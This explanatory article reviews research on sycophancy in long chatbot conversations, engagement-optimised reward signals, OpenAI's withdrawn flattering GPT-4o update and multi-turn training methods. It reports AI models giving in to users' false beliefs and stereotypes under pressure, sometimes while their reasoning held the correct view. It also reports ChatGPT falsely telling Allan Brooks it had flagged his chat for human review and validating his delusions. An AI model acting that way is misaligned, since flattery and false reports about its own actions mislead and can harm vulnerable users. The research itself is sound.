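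One such user believes that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still gave that answer at the ninth turn but agreed with the user at the twelfth. The test has 100 false beliefs of this kind and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A model fails only if it asserts the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth in its own words. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had failed by a given turn.

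| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the false-fact figures include between 2 and 8 questions that it got wrong before any pressure. A five-turn test would have missed a large share of the failures, including all of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures on stereotypes.

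These totals can only rise, so they don't show that a long history makes a model easier to sway. A better test is the share of remaining conversations that fail in each further block of five turns. On false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 34% of the remaining questions in turns 6 to 10, 21% in turns 11 to 15, and about 7% in each of the last two blocks. DeepSeek's figures for the same blocks were 52%, 38%, 33% and 20%. The risk mostly fell from block to block, although the questions that remain are probably the ones on which a model is hardest to sway.

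For the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the failures they examined. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. Reminding a model of the facts is unlikely to help in such cases.

Emotional appeals were the most effective kind of pressure, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. Emotional messages also moved models away from their usual character in the conversations Lu and colleagues studied, so the two effects may be related.

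The rates depend heavily on how the user is simulated. Against a fixed script, DeepSeek gave in on 20% of false facts by the fifth turn, less than half its rate against the adaptive user. Few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns with a new argument each time. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 88.

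### Does a long history make a model more agreeable?

In Tang and colleagues' test, the conversation gets longer as the pressure increases. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of history and pressure by using histories unrelated to the question. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary requests, each in one continuous conversation. These conversations averaged 90 messages. The researchers then added one of ten new questions to each history and had five models answer.

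Each of the ten questions describes a personal conflict and asks whether the writer was in the wrong. All come from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer was at fault in any way. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without a history, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model was given either the student's conversation or a short profile of the student drawn from it.

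| Model | No history | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the tens of thousands of words it summarised, so length is not the main cause in those models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have encouraged the models to take the user's side.

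Some models became more agreeable after reading any long text. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated artificial ones of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama also wrote nonsense after 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers left those cases out.

The study compared a long history with no history, so it can't show whether agreement keeps growing between, say, the tenth message and the ninetieth. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that agreement doesn't have to grow.

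Models that give way to a user may also keep agreeing in later turns. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that this happened often in SycEval, a 2025 test. But according to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval counts every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user gave a good reason for the change. Tang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their simulated user is always wrong.

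### A million-word conversation

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement includes no figures for how often this happens or after how many turns.

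The best-known case of a long chat going wrong involved Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune* that ChatGPT convinced Brooks, over 300 hours and more than a million words, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Citing *The New York Times*, Nolan adds that Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

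Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks realised the truth, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and repeated this when Brooks questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot flag conversations for human review. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which at first sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

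Adler also ran some of the messages through programs that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built to detect unhealthy patterns in chats. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

These figures measure how agreeable ChatGPT was, but not whether it became more agreeable as the conversation went on. Testing that would require comparing early and late messages, or asking the same questions in a new conversation. The model may have been unusually agreeable from the start, since the episode took place in May 2025, weeks after OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that it admitted was too flattering, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. The false claim about human review might equally have appeared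 in the first turn of a new chat.

The case does resemble the controlled results in some ways. The models Lu and colleagues tested drifted most when users confided in them or pressed them about consciousness. Researchers at Stanford University studied people who had delusional spirals with chatbots, and found that most believed the chatbot was sentient and formed a strong relationship with it. Because the study included only people who had such spirals, it can't show how likely these conversations are to end badly.

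Models also differ in how they respond to delusional users. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test at the City University of New York and King's College London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down. Given Gemini's poor result in this test, it may have helped Brooks partly because it had not taken part in his three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, though the two cases may also have involved different versions of Gemini.

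### What OpenAI changed

By August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model. The company reported that GPT-5 gave unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, though this figure is not specific to long chats. In October, OpenAI published an estimate, reported by The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

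OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise warning signs as they build up, because a request that looks harmless on its own may look alarming after what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

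In OpenAI's tests on long single conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. With safety summaries across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before the change, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, with very different levels of remaining risk to users.

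The tests also used conversations that OpenAI designed to be difficult, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Santa Clara University quotes a general warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Independent researchers could check OpenAI's claim by making the same sensitive request after conversations of different lengths, much as Jain and colleagues did with personal advice.

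Safety summaries carry some context forward, whereas Microsoft's limit on Bing cleared it. Clearing the history removes whatever has led a model to misbehave, but it also removes the user's earlier signs of distress. A summary can keep those signs without the rest of the conversation, but it can also preserve a mistake. In OpenAI's evaluation, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat a later chat as suspicious. OpenAI also found that in everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

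## Choosing each reply for immediate approval

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew as too flattering was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such reactions are attractive training data because they are free and each applies to a particular reply, but users give them before they know where the reply will lead. Two years earlier, a smaller company, Chai Research, had also used users' reactions to choose replies, and it measured how this changed conversation length and the number of users who came back.

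### Best-of-N selection

Chai's app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested a way to make the chatbot more engaging without retraining the model that writes the replies. The method, *best-of-N selection*, has three steps at every turn:

1. The chatbot samples *N* different replies to the same history. Chai normally used four.
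2. A reward model gives each reply a score *R*, its estimate of the probability that the user will find the reply engaging.
3. The app sends the reply with the highest score and discards the others.

In the notation used for conversations earlier,

$$r_t=\underset{r\in\{r^1,\dots,r^N\}}{\arg\max}\;R(r\mid h_t)$$

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters was large enough to serve as the reward model.

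Chai took most of its labels from user behaviour in 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest scheme, a reply counts as engaging if the user sent another message, and as not engaging if the conversation ended there. A conversation with 20 replies therefore supplies 19 positive examples and one negative one, even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the last reply. Requiring two further messages instead of one made conversations longer still, but requiring four or eight brought no extra benefit.

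Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* sampled replies can make a rare habit common. Suppose one reply in ten ends on a cliffhanger, and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The chosen reply then ends on a cliffhanger with probability $1-0.9^N$, which is 34% with four samples and 81% with 16, although the chatbot itself has not changed.

### Longer chats and returning users

In the main test, Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to different reward models and followed each group for 30 days. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the "retry" button, which asks for a different one. A third predicted whether the user would do both. The table shows changes relative to a group with no reward model.

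| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last is less likely to be. The paper's abstract links conversations up to 70% longer to the retention gain of over 30%, but in this test the group with that retention gain had conversations only 16.8% longer.

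All three reward models lowered the retry rate by about the same amount, so the number of retries can't explain why retention differed. Irvine and colleagues don't identify the cause.

They also tried using explicit ratings. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. Avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have lengthened conversations more than seeking the top rating did.

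### Reasons to send another message

It is reasonable to assume that people talk to an entertainment app for longer when they enjoy it, but this assumption is much weaker for other uses. Someone who asks a tax question may write again because the first answer was wrong, while a complete answer may end the conversation and so count as a failure under Chai's simplest labels.

Return visits have a similar weakness as a measure. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* gives the example of a tutor that teaches less in each session, so that the student has to come back more often. If a company counts only visits, this tutor will beat a better one in an *A/B test*, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users.

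Continuation also depends on speed, so a developer who uses it to measure quality is partly measuring how fast the servers are. Raising *N* from 4 to 8 lengthened Chai's conversations by 6.9%, but one second of artificial delay shortened them by 3% and two seconds by 6%. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found a similar effect in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long, after adjusting for answer length, the share of users who asked a second question fell by about two percentage points.

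### What the GPT-4o update rewarded

OpenAI finished releasing its update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, gave a favourite example from Reddit, in which ChatGPT called a user's idea for selling literal "shit on a stick" genius and worth an investment of $30,000.

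Chai had filtered its chatbot's replies without changing the model, whereas OpenAI trained the model itself. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

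A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the frank reply wins by 0.7 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give the real weights.

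OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation combines two problems. A click can fail to reflect how a reply affects later turns, and it can also be a bad measure of the reply itself. Better judgement of single replies would have caught the praise for the business idea, which a careful reader would have rejected without seeing what the user did next. It would not help when a reply looks good to any careful reader but makes the rest of the conversation worse.

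### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users who tried the new version in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

Those A/B tests measured thumbs clicks, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. The update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the updated model was likely to do well on a test that counted them. An independent check would have needed a measure that the training had not rewarded.

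OpenAI writes that some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The accounts differ on how explicit the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released the model because the user data looked good.

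According to The Decoder, HH, the flattering model, won its A/B tests because people returned to it more often, even though return visits cover a longer period than a click. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't help much if the company is still measuring engagement.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the old version of the model the next day. It added tests for sycophancy, committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional early-testing phase. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but did not explain how it would measure this.

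Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI did not give up on such data. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that chief executive Sam Altman called that December for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. The phrase could cover careful or careless uses.

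### Five turns with a child or an expert

The April update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much harm came from judging replies one at a time. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) studied this more directly in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, using simulated five-turn conversations. A *contextual bandit* is a program that chooses one action for the current situation and learns from the immediate reward. Best-of-N selection on users' reactions similarly treats a chat as a series of separate choices.

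The simulated user was either a child or an expert. Each reply got a score that combined its helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. The whole conversation then got a single score of 0 or 1.

The two scores can conflict. Suppose a detailed reply rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while a gentler one rates 0.6 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the detailed reply scores 0.78 and the gentler one 0.66. The program would send the detailed reply to both the expert and the child, even if it suits only the expert.

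In the simulation, replies that were each acceptable on their own lowered the score of the whole conversation. Rastogi and colleagues present the conversation results only as graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. To address the problem, they use the plentiful per-turn feedback to learn a range of ways to reply, then use the scarcer conversation scores to choose among them. This is a limited form of training on conversation-level reward.

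The experiment shows that good turns can add up to a bad conversation, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose users with different needs and a per-turn score that could conflict with the final one. A score of 0 or 1 also can't distinguish a slightly disappointing conversation from a harmful one.

### Ratings now and effects later

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training that serves immediate preferences and neglects long-term consequences. The paper presents an argument but doesn't test it. Other work from 2026 has begun to compare what people like with what happens to them.

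In the largest comparison, reported in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude by their *disempowerment potential*. This is the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users apparently sent unchanged. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

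When there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for example when they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, but when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, it was still above average, probably because most of them had not noticed. A later rating therefore corrects an earlier one only if the user discovers the problem.

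This evidence is suggestive but limited. The signs of harmful action often included regret, which almost guarantees a low rating. Sharma and colleagues also compared different conversations, not the same user's opinion before and after. Severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary Claude conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then used best-of-N selection to test a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones, whereas choosing by raw thumbs-up ratings might have raised it. The model that classified the replies was inconsistent, and Sharma and colleagues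 caution that the true effect may be even smaller than they measured.

In one experiment, people liked a sycophantic chatbot that seems to have done them some harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot when they could also choose a neutral or a challenging one. Yet participants assigned to it reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the others did, although they spent as much time with other people as before. Perhaps they had discussed conflicts with a chatbot that took their side, and came away with a worse opinion of the people involved.

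Heavy use is also a poor sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Of the 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who chatted more intensively at first were more likely to be using a chatbot at the follow-up. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Neither result proves that the chatbots caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use them more. But a company that measured only retention would count these heavy users as successes.

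None of these studies had the same person rate the same reply immediately and again weeks later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for such repeated ratings, since some advice can't be judged until the user has acted on it.

### What immediate reactions are good for

Developers have practical reasons to keep using per-turn signals. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for wellbeing, accepts that preferences collected within a single session are cheap to gather and easy to optimise. More data can also help. At Chai, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times as large added about 5.

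Retention data accumulate much more slowly. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in 30-day retention from 10% to 11%, a company needs about 15,000 users in each group and a month of waiting. This produces one comparison between two versions of a chatbot and doesn't show which of the hundreds of replies each person read made the difference, whereas a thumbs-down is at least tied to a particular reply. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning slower effects, such as users losing skills, into rewards or limits for training, but a developer would still have to work out which replies caused them.

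Per-turn signals can also correlate with better measures of quality until a model is trained on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would click thumbs-up. Both predictions correlated strongly with the developers' reward model, but they were unsuitable as direct training rewards because of how people behave in conversation.

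Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the prediction model learned to rate long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to favour flattery. And because some kinds of chat attract more positive clicks than others, the model could predict clicks well from the kind of chat instead of the quality of the reply.

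After trying and failing to use these signals more directly, the developers kept them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Negative reactions may be more reliable than positive ones for this purpose. In Chai's test, predicting which replies would avoid one or two stars worked better than predicting which would get four, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people give it to both correct answers and flattery.

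## Training on the last turn or on the whole conversation

To improve a model's replies in conversation, developers often take a finished conversation from a dataset, treat everything before the final reply as a fixed prompt, and train the model on that reply alone. This shortcut lets them use any single-turn training method unchanged. Gao and colleagues compared it with training on whole conversations. In its simplest form, the shortcut left the model worse at the fifth turn than it had been before training, while training on the model's own conversations made it better.

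### Whose histories the model learns from

Training only on the last turn ignores any benefit a response would have later in the conversation. A clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it could have led to, because the conversation stops at the question. Yet the model applies what it has learned at every turn, including the first.

The shortcut also trains the model on conversations whose earlier replies came from another model or from an older version of the same one. In use, the earlier replies are the model's own, with its own mistakes and habits. This mismatch is called *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it later receives.

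Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of its replies when the history resembles its training data, but in 20% once the history contains one of its own mistakes. By the tenth turn, it has a 17% chance of having already made a mistake, so its average error rate on that turn is 5%. A test on histories from the dataset would still show 2%.

*Found in Conversation* has good evidence that it matters who wrote the earlier replies. After some initial training on example conversations, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6% of sharded maths problems. Chen and colleagues then trained it further on the final answers alone. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself during training. So training only the last turn can work well, provided that the model wrote the earlier replies.

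### How REFUEL compares two replies

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, deals with both weaknesses of the shortcut. It builds each training example in four steps:

1. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The program picks one turn at random, goes back to the history at that point and has the model write a different reply.
3. The model and the simulated user continue from the new reply to the end.
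4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.

The difference between the two scores tells the model how strongly to favour one reply over the other. To see why, write $h$ for the history at the chosen turn and $Q(h,r)$ for the Q-value of reply $r$, its expected final score. Training should make replies with high Q-values more likely without changing the model too much at once. The best compromise between these aims has an exact formula:

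$$\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid h)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid h)\,e^{\eta Q(h,r)}}{Z(h)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities before and after the update, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. $Z(h)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1, but nobody can calculate it directly because it is a sum over every possible reply.

Comparing two replies avoids this problem. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

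$$Q(h,r)=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid h)}+\frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z(h)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to the same history, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for a second reply $r'$. The Q-values are still unknown, but the score of one finished conversation is an unbiased estimate of a Q-value, meaning that it is right on average. With $R$ and $R'$ as the two final scores, the loss that training tries to minimise is

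$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid h)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid h)}\right]-\big[R-R'\big]\right)^2$$

The first bracket measures how far the update has moved the model towards $r$ and away from $r'$. The second is the target, the difference between the final scores. Squaring penalises a change that is too large or too small.

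In the Lisbon example, suppose the current model has a 60% chance of producing the itinerary and a 10% chance of producing the question about walking, and $\eta$ is 0.1. (A real reply of several hundred words has a tiny probability, but only the ratios matter.) The program continues the conversation with the wheelchair user's family from each reply. The conversation scores 12 with the question and 9 with the itinerary, so the target is 3. Before the update, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is (0 − 3)² = 9. If the update raises the question's probability to 12% and lowers the itinerary's to 58%, the first part becomes about 2.2 and the loss falls to 0.7. The loss reaches 0 when the odds of the question against the itinerary have risen by 35%.

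With a family that walks well, the itinerary scores 16 and the target is −4. The prediction that minimises squared loss is the average of the targets. If the itinerary suits one family in four, that average is ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 4 = 1.25, which equals the difference between the Q-values of 12 and 10.75. The odds of asking should then rise by about 13%.

Gao and colleagues prove that if the model fits these targets well on average, it can do nearly as well as any strategy its own conversations cover. The guarantee doesn't extend to strategies the model never tries. For example, if the model never asks a question, no pair of replies will contain one.

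### Win rates from the first turn to the fifth

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model with the original at each turn of 500 test conversations. A win rate of 50% means no change.

The first four rows of the table use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends. "Old" histories and replies come from the dataset, and "own" histories come from the model's conversations with the simulated user.

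| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, old histories, old replies | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 |
| Last turn, old histories, new replies | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Last turn, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Any turn, old histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| REFUEL (any turn, own histories) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
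| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

At the fifth turn, REFUEL beat the simplest alternative by 16 points. Letting the model write new final replies added 6.2 points, letting it write the conversation histories too added another 9.4, and training on any turn instead of only the last added just 0.8. The model's own histories also helped the two other single-turn methods in the study, adding 3.6 points to each at the fifth turn.

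Training on earlier turns helped more in the middle of the conversation, raising the win rate by between four and five points at the third and fourth turns. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so these smaller differences are less certain than the 16-point one.

In short conversations, REFUEL did worse than last-turn training with old histories and new replies. Its win rate at the first turn was 55.2%, compared with 60.0% for last-turn training. Averaged over a whole conversation, REFUEL's win rate was lower in conversations of one or two turns and higher in those of three or more.

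The trained 8B model also beat Llama 3.1 70B at the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model had the higher average over all five, at 61.2% against 56.6%. The rise in REFUEL's win rate means that its lead over the original model grew, which could happen even if both models' replies got worse over the conversation.

In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on one dataset and 82.8% on the other, while last-turn training on the model's own histories won 73.4% and 80.2%. Since the messages were fixed, REFUEL's advantage can't have come from drawing useful information out of the user. Training on any turn with old histories won only 34.4% on the first dataset, though it won 78.6% on the second.

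### Preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL needs a reward model that gives each conversation a score. People often find it easier to say which of two conversations they prefer, and such preferences don't always fit a single scale. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore train directly on preferences between finished conversations. They look for the model

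$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers a conversation with model $\pi$ to one with model $\pi'$. The formula selects the model that does best against its strongest rival. To approach it, their method, *multi-turn preference optimisation* (MTPO), has the current model hold two conversations from the same starting point and makes the replies in the preferred one more likely.

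Their main experiment compares this method with training on ratings of single replies, using a tutoring task. A teacher model explains a topic to a student model that learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher starts without this information. In one sample conversation, the teacher keeps lecturing until the student gives up, while in another it agrees to try a discussion and the student follows the lesson. Gemini Ultra chose the better of two lessons by criteria such as clarity and encouraging questions.

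The judge preferred MTPO's lessons to those of a model trained on single-turn ratings in well over 90% of comparisons when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, and in 72% when it had 770 million. The single-turn raters had instructions to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, but this worked much less well than letting raters see how the conversation turned out.

Continuing the conversation from each reply before rating them didn't help the single-turn version much either. Shani and colleagues point out that such ratings reflect how the old model would have continued, so they become outdated as training changes the model. This resembles covariate shift, except that the mismatch is in the later turns of the conversation rather than the earlier ones.

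The experiment shows that MTPO trained a model to match its judge's preferences, which is how Shani and colleagues describe its aim. Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, the student was a small language model, and no test measured the student's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone learned more.

### Looking a few turns ahead with CollabLLM

The strongest evidence from real users comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. Like REFUEL, their method rewards a reply for what happens after it, but it simulates only the next few turns. The *multiturn-aware reward* of a reply $r_t$ is

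$$\text{MR}(r_t\mid h_t,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(c\mid g)\,\big|\,h_t,r_t\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $c$ is the conversation including the simulated turns, and the average runs over the ways it might continue. In training, Wu and colleagues looked two turns ahead and averaged three simulated continuations. The score of each conversation has three parts:

$$R^*(c\mid g)=S(c,g)-\min(\lambda n,1)+J(c)$$

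$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalises length, where $n$ is the number of tokens. $J$ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. For code and maths, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so every extra 1,000 tokens added 0.5 to the penalty, up to its limit of 1.

One example shows how looking ahead changes the reward. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM first asks which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge rating the helpfulness of each reply on its own favours the code. A test of task success gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward includes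 two or three simulated later turns, the question scores clearly higher.

### Three simulated tasks

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for three tasks: writing a document, solving a programming problem and solving a hard maths problem. GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew the goal but revealed it gradually. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM that kept learning from new conversations during training.

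| Task | Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| | Thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Code | Programs that passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| | Thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Maths | Correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
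| | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| | Thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model, but the gains are small in absolute terms. On maths, accuracy rose by four percentage points, or eight more correct answers out of 200, and the model still failed on most problems. Interactivity improved far more, but the reward included a rating of interactivity, so an improvement was expected.

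In a further trial on documents, looking one, two or three turns ahead gave better results than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward also covered task success, length and interactivity. This is the best evidence that looking ahead helped, because the other comparisons were between a trained model and an untrained one.

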